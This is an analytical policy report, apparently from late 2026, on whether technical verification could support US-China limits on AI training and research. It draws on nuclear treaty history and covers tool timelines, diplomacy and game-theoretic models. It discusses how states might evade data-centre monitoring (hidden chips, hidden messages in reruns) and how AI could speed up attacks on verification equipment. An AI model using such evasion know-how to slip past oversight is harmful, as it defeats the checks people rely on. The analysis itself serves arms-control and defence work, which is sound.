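Fast detection and response keep *q* close to one half.

| Value of winning (*w*) | Chance of catastrophe (*c*) | Highest safe chance of winning by defecting first (*q*) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 10% | 74% |
| 2 | 10% | 56% |
| 2 | 33% | 75% |
| 2 | 0% | 50% |

In the last row, even immediate detection would only just remove the temptation. A commitment device is therefore least likely to hold a government that places a high value on winning and sees little danger in the race. The percentages are only illustrative, because the model assumes that losing the race is as bad as a catastrophe and that both sides share the same estimates.

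### What happened when states left

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran explicitly aimed to lengthen breakout, which here meant the time Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. The American government estimated that time at two to three months before the deal. The deal was meant to raise it to at least a year and keep it there for ten years.

Iran agreed to run about 5,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and put most of the others into storage under international seal. It could enrich uranium only to 3.67 per cent and keep no more than 300 kilograms of it, so it sent about 11 tonnes of enriched material to Russia. These limits mattered because a stockpile of enriched uranium reduces the work left to make a bomb. Enriching uranium to 20 per cent takes about nine tenths of the enrichment work needed for a bomb. A large stockpile is therefore similar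 to the partly trained model in the example.

The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018, although inspectors had found Iran in compliance. Nothing in the deal penalized Washington for leaving. Iran kept to the limits for about a year, then broke them in stages. It exceeded the stockpile limit in 2019 and was enriching uranium to 60 per cent by April 2021. In early 2023 a senior Pentagon official said Iran could make enough fissile material for one bomb in about 12 days. Iran could reinstall the stored centrifuges and build better ones, but it had to replace the uranium it had sent abroad.

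Under the deal, United Nations sanctions would also return automatically 30 days after a participant complained of a serious breach, unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. This meant that no ally of Iran could protect it with a veto. The United States tried to use this "snapback" in 2020, but most of the Council said it had lost the right by leaving the deal. Britain, France and Germany used it in August 2025, and the sanctions formally returned the next month. Russia and China rejected the move as invalid, and enforcement still depended on governments even though the procedure was automatic.

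Other agreements show the same difference between removing a capability and storing it.

| Agreement | What lengthened breakout | What the state kept | What happened when a party left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naval treaties, 1922 and 1930 | Scrapped warships, which took years to replace | Shipyards | Japan gave two years' notice in 1934, and its rivals had time to build too |
| North Korean nuclear freeze, 1994 | A closed reactor and sealed fuel | About 8,000 used fuel rods containing plutonium | North Korea expelled inspectors in 2002, said it had processed the rods by the next year, and tested a bomb in 2006 |
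| Iran nuclear deal, 2015 | Exported uranium and fewer working centrifuges | Stored centrifuges and expertise | Breakout fell from about a year to about 12 days by 2023 |

North Korea's fuel rods and Iran's centrifuges were both under international seal. The seals let inspectors detect when a state broke out of its agreement but did little to slow it down. Sealed AI chips would have the same weakness. An agreement that destroyed surplus chips or moved them abroad would bind its members more firmly, but they would also find it harder to accept.

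### Which devices bind?

No device on this list can bind a great power permanently. The strongest devices take away something the state would need time to replace, and even these fail if it has secretly kept enough chips or a good enough model. The others change how much a state would lose by leaving the agreement, or how soon its rivals would find out.

| Device | Effect on a state that wants to leave |
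|---|---|
| Destroying chips or moving them abroad | Binds until the state can replace them |
| Data centres the other side can disable | Binds for the chips at those sites, if models cannot leave |
| Joint licences and shared keys | Would bind existing chips while the lock holds, but nobody has built such a system |
| Money held as a deposit | Raises the cost, probably by too little for a great power |
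| Chip sales that depend on compliance | Raises the cost for importers |
| Release of secrets after a breach | Reduces the benefit, if the secrets are recent |
| Small reciprocal steps | Limits what either side can lose at once, and exposes cheating early |
| Seals on stored chips | Makes leaving visible, but barely slows it |

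## Can the technology be ready in time?

Most of the tools described so far are designs or small prototypes, and governments that wanted to limit automated AI research in 2027 would have to do so without them. Whether the tools are ready in time depends on how long they take to build and how soon AI reaches the capabilities that an agreement would limit.

### How long the tools might take

One of the shorter estimates is that equipment letting the United States and China monitor each other's data centres would take one to two years to prepare. It comes from Plan A, a detailed proposal for an agreement between the two countries, as described in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published the plan in July 2026. The blog's author is a supporter who contributed to the plan and had recently recommended grants to groups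 developing the equipment.

Other estimates range from no time at all to five years, mainly because they cover different tools.

| Tool | Estimated time | Who estimated it |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors who count chips | Could start at once | Scher and Thiergart |
| Devices added to existing data centres | As little as several months of focused work | Harack and colleagues |
| Monitoring equipment for Plan A | 1 to 2 years | Astral Codex Ten |
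| One type of secure processor, added to existing chips | Less than 2 years to design and test | Scher and Thiergart |
| Secure mechanisms inside new chips | 18 months to 4 years to develop, then years to spread | An estimate cited by Ansari |
| Checks on what data centres compute, strong enough for rival states | 5 years of serious effort | Harack and colleagues |

These figures describe working time, so they give little indication of completion dates until somebody starts the work. Scher and Thiergart made their estimate for the secure processor in November 2024, and two years later nobody has built one.

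### How soon AI might automate its own research

AI companies have set earlier dates than most independent forecasters. IFP's August report collected several forecasts, including one from METR, which measures AI capabilities. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil disagree about the chance of an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself until it is more competent than any human expert.

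| Source | Goal or forecast | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, January 2026 | One generation of AI may build the next by itself | 2027 or January 2028 |
| OpenAI | Goal of a "true automated researcher" | March 2028 |
| Kokotajlo, November 2026 | More than 50% chance of an intelligence explosion | Before 2029 |
| Erdil, November 2026 | About 20% chance of an intelligence explosion | Before 2029 |
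| METR's simple model | AI can do over 99% of AI research tasks | 2032 |
| Erdil | Median forecast for full automation | 2040 |

The table mixes different events, and OpenAI's date is a target that the company could miss. OpenAI first announced it in October 2025 and was still aiming for it in September 2026.

None of these dates is a strict deadline for verification. IFP points out that full automation might only keep AI improving at its current pace, because experiments need scarce chips and each new improvement may be harder to find. In that case, tools that arrived a year or two late would still be useful. But if automation suddenly sped up progress, governments would want an agreement in force beforehand.

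### Who is building the tools

IFP's figure of barely 50 people worldwide counts only those working on technical AI verification. More people than that have relevant skills. In May 2026, more than 100 researchers and engineers attended a workshop on the subject, held alongside a leading computer security conference. The research organisation FAR.AI, which hosted the workshop with the Center for AI Safety, reports in *AViD Workshop 2026* that many of the approaches were not yet ready to deploy at scale.

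One of the most promising verification technologies was a way to prove which version of a model is running. This seemed possible with current methods, and companies have their own reasons to want it, such as detecting whether an employee has tampered with a model. Anthropic has publicly committed to building a prototype. There is less commercial demand for checks on training, and they are further from being ready.

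Two firms are testing equipment on real AI hardware. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes how the firm is connecting network taps to a rack of Nvidia H200s and rerunning samples of the recorded work with DiFR, which allows for rounding differences. Lucid Computing, a startup, has put monitoring equipment on racks of H100 servers and invited a government-funded team to attack it. That team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including failures. This is a good arrangement because a company that chose its own tests would be tempted to choose easy ones.

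The results so far leave a lot to do. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, an online analysis, considers a rule that allows data centres to run models but not train them. Its author would be confident that the checks substantially slowed training if they did at least one of three things:

- account for more than 95 per cent of the chips' computing or memory
- wipe the chips' memory every few minutes
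- rerun outputs closely enough to reduce the room for hidden messages below 0.01 per cent.

The author knew of no prototype that met any of these thresholds. In an early test, Amodo's engineers reportedly took about 24 hours to wipe one rack in a way they could prove, and left more than 100 terabytes of storage unwiped. That is nearly 300 times slower than a wipe every five minutes. Moving long-term storage out of the racks might cut the time to about 43 minutes.

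Philanthropy pays for some of this work. The workshop's organisers offered small research grants at short notice, and the funder Coefficient Giving ran an incubator for people who wanted to start organisations or join existing ones. IFP offered $10,000 for each winning proposal, plus help in finding a team and further money. No large new source of funding appears to have emerged since August. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert who had reviewed the field, concluded on 1 December in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the technical tools were still not ready to deploy.

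### The programme that IFP proposes

IFP notes that no organisation is responsible for making sure the tools are ready if governments need them soon. It proposes a consortium led jointly by industry and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's main office for testing AI. The consortium would decide what the tools must be able to verify and by when, then pay teams to build them.

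| Part of the programme | Purpose | Apparent status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Consortium | Set goals and deadlines, and distribute money | Proposal |
| Hardware test sites | Let teams install devices and try to break them | Lucid and Amodo have small sites of their own, but there is no shared one |
| Prizes for narrow problems | Attract new people and faster methods | Proposal |
| Adversarial contest | Test complete systems against cheating | Lucid and others are developing the idea |
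| Verifiable data centre | Show that the parts work together at a reasonable cost | Proposal |
| Research by DARPA and the National Science Foundation | Build prototypes that have no commercial market, and fund the science behind them | Proposal |

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran Project Vela when it was called ARPA. The National Science Foundation (NSF) has already set aside $1.5 billion over ten years for a new kind of independent laboratory, and some of these laboratories could work on verification.

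The test sites address the problem that few university groups can afford to experiment on modern AI hardware. A single server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and a full rack can cost more than $3 million. IFP thinks an ideal cluster for prototypes might cost tens of millions. That is probably less than Vela's branch on underground explosions spent in its second year, even without adjusting for inflation.

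Prizes suit problems with a clear measure of success, such as the speed of zero-knowledge proofs. An earlier set of competitions called ZPrize paid out over $4 million for faster cryptography of this kind. Average speeds rose by a factor of 2.3 to 11.3, depending on the category, and by up to 150 in one category. An 11.3-fold speedup would cut the 803-second proof in the test described earlier to 71 seconds.

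The contest would be closer to the conditions of a treaty. Each team, perhaps from a company or a national AI institute, would run real AI work on a small cluster and sign mock agreements with the others, for example to run models but not train them. A team could win money by breaking an agreement without being caught, or by proving that another team had broken one. IFP concedes that contestants would not match the skill of a major intelligence agency. It also wants experts to look for weaknesses that contestants could not exploit, such as an engineer who could be blackmailed.

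China might be less willing to trust the results of a US-led programme. IFP acknowledges this and would ideally give other governments a role in the work, or at least let them see it, but it puts speed first. This could save time at the start but cause delays later, when Chinese experts would have to examine equipment they had not helped design.

### From prototype to treaty

A working prototype is only the first of several steps. The durations below are illustrative guesses, chosen to roughly match the published estimates for equipment added to existing data centres.

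| Step | What it involves | Optimistic | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Prototype | Combine taps, sensors and reruns on a real cluster | 4 months | 12 months |
| 2. Adversarial testing | Hire skilled attackers, then fix what they find | 4 months | 18 months |
| 3. Joint inspection | Let experts from both states examine and test the design | 3 months | 18 months |
| 4. Manufacture | Make thousands of devices under joint supervision | 3 months | 12 months |
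| 5. Installation | Fit the devices in every declared data centre | 3 months | 12 months |
| 6. Procedures | Agree on sampling, alarms and disputes, and rehearse them | 3 months | 12 months |
| **Total, one step after another** | | **20 months** | **84 months** |

If work began in January 2027 and the steps were done one after another, the system would be ready between August 2028 and the end of 2033. Some steps can overlap. Diplomats could agree on procedures while engineers worked, and factories could start production during the joint inspection, though they would have to scrap the devices if inspectors rejected them. The work would then take 14 to 60 months and finish between February 2028 and the end of 2031.

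The optimistic schedule would finish just before OpenAI's target date, but its length would depend on the prototype, testing, inspection and installation. If each of these four steps independently had an even chance of meeting its optimistic duration, the chance of all four doing so would be only 1 in 16. Halfway between the two schedules, the system would be ready in January 2030, too late for the companies' dates and Kokotajlo's forecast but in time for METR's and Erdil's forecasts.

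The pessimistic durations are not extreme by historical standards. Vela took most of a decade to reach the standard of 1963, and the Senate took two years to approve the threshold treaty after the Joint Verification Experiment.

AI would also change while engineers built the tools. IFP reports that the length of the software tasks AI can complete has been doubling roughly every seven months. At that rate, it would quadruple in 14 months and grow about 380-fold in 60. By then, AI research might look quite different from what a system was designed to detect, so designers would do better to record all of a data centre's work than to look for particular activities.

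### What money cannot speed up

More money would help most with the prototype, manufacture and installation. Funders could buy hardware, pay several teams to try different designs and hire more people to install the devices. But even if they halved the prototype and installation times in the pessimistic schedule, the total with overlapping stages would fall only from 60 months to 48.

Money can also speed up adversarial testing, within limits, by paying for more teams. Suppose a design has one serious flaw that a skilled team would take 12 months to find on average, with the same chance of finding it each month until it does. One team would have a 72 per cent chance of missing the flaw in the first four months, while three teams working independently would have a 37 per cent chance of all missing it. Adding teams helps less if they share the same training and look in the same places. Once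 a team finds a flaw, the designers have to fix it and the teams have to start testing again.

Joint inspection is the hardest step to speed up. It cannot begin until both governments agree to take part, and each side's experts must then convince themselves and sceptical officials at home that the equipment does only what it is meant to do. The long search for electronics that both sides could trust in nuclear inspections shows how slow this can be. Governments could save time by involving the other side's experts from the prototype stage onwards, but IFP's emphasis on speed makes this harder. Developing procedures also depends on diplomacy, but most of that work can proceed alongside the engineering.

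### Can AI speed up the engineering?

One reply to this pessimism is that AI itself will do much of the work. It can already write software, search for flaws and help design experiments, and a programme that started in 2027 would have much better tools than Vela's engineers had.

If AI made prototyping and adversarial testing four times faster, the pessimistic schedule would shrink from 60 months to about 38, and the optimistic one from 14 to 8. The whole project would go less than twice as fast because joint inspection and installation would take as long as before. Inspectors might need longer if they suspected that a rival's AI had hidden something in the design.

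AI can speed up attacks on the tools as well. In early 2026 Anthropic reported that its Mythos model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. IFP estimates that AI's abilities in cyber operations double about every five months. In the pessimistic schedule, 30 months pass between the end of adversarial testing and the end of installation, which is enough time for six doublings. By that measure, the equipment would face attackers 64 times as capable as those it was tested against. In the optimistic schedule the gap is six months, or a little more than one doubling.

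Defenders have some advantages. At the AViD workshop, the computer scientist Adam Chlipala discussed how cheaper formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a program meets its specification, could eliminate many vulnerabilities. AI should make such proofs easier to write. They are most useful for small devices with a single job, like a network tap that only hashes traffic, and they would not stop someone from opening the device. Both states would still have to keep testing the equipment after installation, and any repair would need a new joint inspection. An agreement should therefore include a fast way to approve repairs.

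### Shutting down first

Another reply is that governments could start before the tools are ready, with a crude agreement to close data centres, and reopen them as the tools become available. David (in Somerville) expects that a treaty to pause training today would probably work this way, with inspectors and satellites confirming that the sites stayed shut.

Data centres could restart in stages. The first to reopen might run only approved models, because this is easier to check than training. Plan A proposes this order, and Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, sees growing interest in it among researchers. Some text services might return even sooner on the chips with slowed connections mentioned earlier. Scher and Thiergart think this option would need only minor changes to existing technology and no access to anyone's code.

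Lui warns against putting most of the field's effort into this first stage. Checks on training are arguably harder to build, but they would let some training continue under agreed limits. Without them, companies could sell their existing models but not train better ones, and would press their governments to leave the agreement.

A shutdown also gains only limited time, because hidden chips would keep working. Plan A's forecasters expect to locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Epoch AI estimates that China has 1.12 million chips, so if China hid the other 1.5 per cent, it would have about 17,000 hidden chips. At the rate used earlier, these would take about 17 months to complete a training run of 3 × 10²⁶ operations, or less with better algorithms. The forecasters are less worried, because they think a secret project of this size would need more than a decade to produce an intelligence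 explosion. A shutdown therefore gains much more time if the danger comes from a long process of self-improvement than if a single large model would be dangerous by itself.

The greatest difficulty is the cost of keeping data centres closed. If work on the tools began only when the shutdown did, most data centres would stay closed for 14 months to five years under the overlapping schedule. Governments might tolerate 14 months in an emergency, but probably not five years. They would be tempted to reopen the sites with equipment that had not passed its tests.

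Early research would help even if the technology were not ready by any of the forecast dates. Engineers can build prototypes and test them against attacks before any government has agreed to a treaty. If they had finished both steps when a shutdown began, only joint inspection and installation would remain, and the shutdown would last 6 to 30 months.

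## Would better verification change what the United States and China agree to?

Joint inspection would need both governments to cooperate. So far the United States and China have agreed to discuss AI, to set up a line for warning each other about incidents and, by the American account, to keep people involved in major military decisions. These agreements do not limit AI development.

### What the two governments have agreed

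China announced a dialogue on AI as a formal result of the Beijing summit in May 2026, but Washington at first issued no matching statement, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. In September, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York. They discussed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that threatened national security, according to Lim and Kok's *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026).

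Both governments published the outcome after President Xi's visit to Washington later that week. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts, which are nearly identical except that the American one calls AI "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term. The governments set up a dialogue on risks and benefits, as well as a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

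American and Chinese security experts had described one possible use a week earlier. If an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, the victim might have only minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked it, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). With a working channel, the other government could quickly explain that its system had malfunctioned. But a government that had attacked on purpose would probably give the same explanation, so even a hotline works better when there is evidence to support what is said over it. IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes a fuller arrangement that includes technical officials and industry representatives and ends with a joint review of each incident.

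The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Using ship defences that shoot down incoming missiles automatically would break the first promise but perhaps not the second.

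The Chinese account is vaguer. In *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026), a Russian-language report by the state news agency Xinhua, Xi calls on both countries to prevent AI risks and keep AI under human control, but that sentence does not mention military decisions.

| Commitment | What it requires | Verification |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue, September | Exchanging views on risks and benefits | None |
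| Incident channel, September | Setting up the channel, with no published rule on what to report | None |
| Human control, reported in November | Involving people in major military decisions, by Bessent's account | None announced |

Lonergan (2026) argues in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that the September measures are confidence-building measures rather than arms control. Such measures are voluntary and aim to prevent misunderstandings, and the September ones have no means of enforcement. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the November statement will work.

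### What each government says about limits

On the day he met Xi in Shenzhen, Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). Earlier that autumn, he said that "whoever wins AI wins". After the summit, Bessent argued that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

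Chinese officials talk more readily about rules than American officials do. In 2023 China published a Global AI Governance Initiative, which called for testing AI systems according to their risk and keeping them under human control. In 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. China also has extensive domestic rules that require companies to register and test their models, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). But these proposals and rules concern how people build and use AI, and do not cap how capable it may become. China's latest five-year plan calls for seizing the "commanding heights" of science and technology, and its foreign ministry has said it has no plans to slow down.

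The two governments therefore agree mainly about accidents and misuse. Each can support measures against those without giving up any of its own progress.

### Chips, copying and trust

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Bessent said that the H200 was still the most advanced Nvidia chip China could buy with a licence, and that China was ordering few of them while it developed its own.

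These controls give the United States something to trade, since it could offer more chips in return for limits on their use. They also make limits look worse to China, which may see an American proposal to cap computing as one more restriction, particularly as it also fears hidden functions in American chips. As China switches to its own chips, American sales records will cover less of its computing, so verifiers will depend more on Chinese factories' records.

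In September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation, training a model on a stronger model's outputs (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). Officials who believe that Chinese companies already copy American models without inside access will be reluctant to let Chinese inspectors into American laboratories. Distillation also weakens a limit on training compute, because it can reproduce some of a model's abilities with far less computing than the original took.

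### A joint paper on verification

On 24 November the Safe AI Forum, a non-profit that brings together Chinese and Western AI scientists, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper on how the two countries might verify AI agreements. Twelve people wrote it, including the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, the AI researcher Sören Mindermann and the Chinese scholars Lu Chuanying and Wang Dong. The paper draws on past cooperation to consider what the two countries could do together, but does not propose a treaty. It also discusses how to turn broad aims into claims that somebody can check.

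They group the methods into three approaches, which they regard as complementary. These correspond roughly to tools already described:

- **Oversight-based verification** relies on people, such as auditors and inspectors with access to a company.
- **Proof-based verification** relies on technical evidence that a verifier can check without seeing the underlying secrets, such as cryptographic proofs.
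- **Infrastructure-based verification** relies on the chips, networks and buildings that AI needs.

If each country promised to deploy only models that had passed an agreed test, auditors could watch the test to check that the developer ran it properly. A cryptographic commitment could show that the deployed model was the one tested, and equipment in the data centre could look for other models running there. Without these last two checks, a developer might pass the test with one model and deploy another.

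Shih and colleagues also discuss how to carry out research that both sides would trust. One way, suggested by Vaynman, is for engineers from both countries to design monitoring devices together. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) assesses whether joint safety research might advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a rival a chance to do harm. It concludes that verification is one of the more suitable subjects. The first trials could use public models and older chips, so that neither country would risk important secrets.

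Such research can also end for political reasons. During the Cold War the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on preventing accidental nuclear detonations. In the 1990s American and Chinese nuclear laboratories worked together on ways to guard and account for nuclear material, and held a joint demonstration in Beijing in 1998. That programme ended after a US congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs. The accusations about distillation could end joint work on AI too.

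The technical approach has drawn some Chinese interest. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong Ting of Tsinghua University argues for relying on tamper-evident records, cryptographic proofs and third-party tests instead of developers' promises. But neither Dong's article nor the joint paper is an official position, and Shih and colleagues say their methods vary in maturity and need further testing and discussion with public authorities.

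### Would a credible option change leaders' minds?

Supporters of early research think that leaders dismiss limits partly because nobody can offer them a version they could check. The best evidence for this is an interview in which Vice President JD Vance was asked whether the United States would pause AI development if the risks became intolerable. He said he did not know, partly because China might not pause as well. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* treats this as a typical case of the assurance dilemma, in which a state would like a deal but cannot be sure that its rival will keep it. A reliable check would resolve Vance's doubt about China, though one remark in an interview does not show that the government would then agree to pause.

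Supporters also argue that preparation is worthwhile even if leaders are uninterested now. IFP says it creates "option value" and recommends that the United States use the new dialogue with China to develop joint guidelines for rapid AI progress and prepare verification measures. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, hoped the September summit would help gain time for research on controlling AI.

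Sceptics include people with opposite views about AI risk. The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative think tank, wanted the government to judge the September summit by whether it strengthened American leverage, made China carry out its earlier promises and avoided strategic concessions. Better verification would help hold China to those promises, but a limit on American AI might well count as a strategic concession. The earlier AI Frontiers commentary strongly supports a slowdown but argues that inspectors could verify one now if politicians wanted it.

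Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* objects to treating the new dialogue as an arms control negotiation. It criticises former Biden administration official Chris McGuire's proposal for safety agreements that would place some constraints on Chinese AI and "modest constraints" on American AI.

Daley gives the most serious reason for doubt. If a large enough lead in AI would give a state a lasting and decisive advantage, the leading state has no incentive to join even a system of mutual warnings, because a warning would help its rival respond. Verification can help states act on a shared interest in restraint, but it cannot create that interest. Nuclear arms control rested partly on each side's acceptance that the other could destroy it, and a state that expects to win the AI race may see no comparable reason to hold back.

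### How the expected lead changes the answer

The disagreement depends heavily on what the leading state expects to win. Suppose the United States is ahead and rates each outcome from 0 to 100. (The numbers are illustrative.) A decisive and lasting lead is worth 100, and a race that leaves neither side dominant is worth 20. An agreement is worth 50 if China complies, but 0 if China cheats undetected. With weak checks there is a 40 per cent chance of undetected cheating, so the agreement is worth 30. With strong checks the chance is 5 per cent, and the agreement is worth 47.5.

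| Chance that the lead proves decisive | Value of racing | Best choice with weak checks | Best choice with strong checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 24 | Agree | Agree |
| 25% | 40 | Race | Agree |
| 50% | 60 | Race | Race |

Better verification changes the decision only in the middle row. Without it, the United States would agree if the chance of a decisive lead were no higher than 12.5 per cent. Better verification raises that limit to about 34 per cent, and perfect verification would raise it only to 37.5 per cent.

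The value of a decisive lead matters as well as the chance of gaining one. If a lead were worth 60 instead of 100, racing in the last row would be worth 40, and strong checks would be enough for an agreement. They would also be enough if the United States believed that the race had a 25 per cent chance of ending in a disaster worth 0, because the value of racing in the last row would fall from 60 to 45. Checks that expose secrets make an agreement less likely. If strong checks exposed secrets worth 10 points to the United States, the agreement would be worth only 37.5 to it, and the United States would race in the middle row too.

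China would see the same choice differently because it is behind. If it gets 0 when the American lead proves decisive and 20 otherwise, racing in the last row is worth only 10 to it, less than even a weakly verified agreement. A trailing state's enthusiasm for limits is therefore poor evidence that the leader will accept them.

But the leader's refusal in the last row assumes equal terms. With strong checks, the agreement is worth 95 points to the two states combined, and racing is worth 70. If China made concessions worth between 12.5 and 37.5 points to the United States, both would do better than in a race. These concessions might include trade terms or a lower limit for China, and McGuire's proposal is a step toward such terms. With unequal terms, an agreement could in principle benefit both sides if the chance of a decisive lead were below about 92 per cent.

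China would be reluctant to accept unequal terms. In 1964 the Soviet Union refused a freeze that would have locked in an American lead, and China would have to trust the United States not to use its remaining advantage later. Still, the calculation suggests that sceptics are right about equal limits when one country is confident of its lead, but go too far if they say that no verified bargain is possible.

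It is unclear which row describes American leaders. Trump's remark about winning suggests the last one, and Bessent thinks China's chip industry is probably many years behind. But the Carnegie Endowment notes how inventive Chinese researchers have been with much less computing power, and doubts that the United States will keep its lead even in safety testing. If China kept catching up for a few years, that might do more than any new sensor to interest American leaders in limits.

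### Agreements that need less verification, and more

How much verification an agreement needs depends on what a state would lose if its rival cheated and how easily the rival could hide the cheating. The table starts with the agreements that need the least verification.

| Agreement | What a state loses if its rival cheats | What it would need to check | Is this possible now? |
|---|---|---|---|
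| Incident warnings | Time and clarity in a crisis | Little, though records would help afterwards | Yes |
| Sharing methods for safety tests | Little, since it can try the methods itself | Whether the methods work | Yes |
| Human control of major military decisions | Protection against an accidental attack | Little before signing, but command systems to confirm compliance | Not reliably |
| Common tests before release | Confidence in its rival's models | That the deployed model is the tested one | With a cooperative company |
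| Advance notice of large training runs | Warning of a breakthrough | Chip records and undeclared runs | Partly |
| A cap on large data centres | Part of its relative computing power | Chip counts and hidden sites | For large sites |
| Limits on training and research | Possibly the race itself | Workloads, small hidden sites and research | Only with very intrusive inspections or shutdowns |

The human-control agreement shows why an agreement can be easy to sign but hard to check. Each government has its own reasons not to let a machine start a war, so the promise is useful even without inspectors. Checking it would mean examining military command systems, which are among the most secret things a state has.

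Sharing safety tests is a more promising next step. The Carnegie Endowment argues that both countries would benefit, since either might make the next breakthrough in testing, and Harack and colleagues rated sharing knowledge about AI risks as already verifiable. Advance notice of training runs is less promising because the verifier has to detect undeclared runs. Daley considers advance notice a weaker bargain than a cap, since both sides can keep developing AI, and thinks it most plausible when neither expects a temporary lead to last.

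MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* drafts the most demanding kind of agreement, in which a single undetected violation might be decisive and the violator could be a small team. The official agreements of 2026 are all in the top half of the table, where a lack of verification technology does not prevent signing. Better tools would matter mainly for the agreements in the lower half, which neither government has publicly offered to negotiate.

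### What would show that verification had become the obstacle?

A government's behaviour would help to distinguish a real worry about cheating from a wish to keep racing.

The clearest sign that better verification would matter would be a conditional offer. If Washington named a specific limit it would accept with adequate checks, and Beijing accepted the same limit, the two governments would then argue about how to check it. The United States and the Soviet Union reached a similar point in the test ban talks, when they disagreed over whether to allow three or seven inspections a year. Other obstacles remained even then, so such a dispute is strong evidence, but not proof, that better verification would lead to an agreement.

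Another sign would be willingness to help develop verification. A government held back mainly by doubts about compliance should fund the missing tools, let foreign engineers take apart samples of its equipment, and open a few data centres for trials. It should also say in advance what test results would satisfy it. If its demands rose after every successful test, as happened with seismology in the 1980s, its doubts about compliance would more likely be an excuse.

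The timing test applied earlier to past treaties would also help show whether better verification led the United States and China to agree to a limit. An agreement soon after a successful joint trial of a verification tool would suggest that the tool mattered, while one that followed a frightening accident or a change in which country was ahead would suggest that politics was the cause.

By early December 2026, neither government had publicly taken any of these steps. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. A small joint trial on a public model would be a modest request for that meeting because it would expose almost nothing. If either government refused, fear of revealing secrets would be a poor explanation.

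## Could advancing these technologies do harm?

A joint trial on a public model would expose few secrets, but a successful one would give governments tools with other uses. Governments could use them to spy, as described earlier, or to control lawful users. The tools could also mislead the states that rely on them, make threats more credible, or give leaders an excuse to delay.

### Surveillance and control

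A government that could monitor and switch off any large group of AI chips could block a critic's research or protect favoured companies from competition. Ansari warns that established AI companies might capture the regulator and authoritarian governments might abuse their control over computing. The few countries that make advanced chips would also gain power over those that buy them.

The US government's record gives some grounds for worry. In the 1990s the National Security Agency developed the Clipper chip, which encrypted phone calls but let government agencies listen in. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* attributes the chip's failure to concerns about privacy and about weaknesses that could leak data. In 2025 Reuters reported that US authorities had secretly put tracking devices in some shipments of AI chips, according to Reason's *Trump's Tracking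 of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). According to James (2026), in *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*, a bipartisan bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order developers to slow or shut down their most powerful models, with fines of up to $20 million a day. The bill would cover only models that cost at least $100 million to train, but a technical off switch would make such orders easier to enforce and to abuse.

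*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft agreement, concedes that governments could misuse its controls. It argues that a race to build superintelligence would be worse, because perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling it. This is a good reason to prefer a working agreement to a race, but a weaker defence of the technologies, since a government could use them on its own citizens and keep racing.

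Designers can make a monitoring system harder to abuse by limiting it to very little hardware. In 2023, fewer than one in 400,000 chips produced were high-end AI chips for data centres, so a system could ignore phones and laptops. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) also recommends leaving out consumer hardware as far as possible. But this protection may not last, because as algorithms improve, the limits would have to fall towards the computing power of ordinary equipment. MIRI's team considers monitoring consumer computers morally undesirable and wants to restrict AI research partly to avoid the need for it.

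Requiring several governments to sign each new rule, as with the joint licences described earlier, would stop any one of them from secretly adding a surveillance function. This requirement protects governments from each other better than it protects citizens from their own government, because the governments might all want more surveillance. Citizens would still need courts, public reporting and protection for whistleblowers.

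Publishing a mechanism's design would let outsiders see what it was supposed to collect, but the finished chip could still contain hidden functions. Publication might also help attackers and reveal trade secrets.

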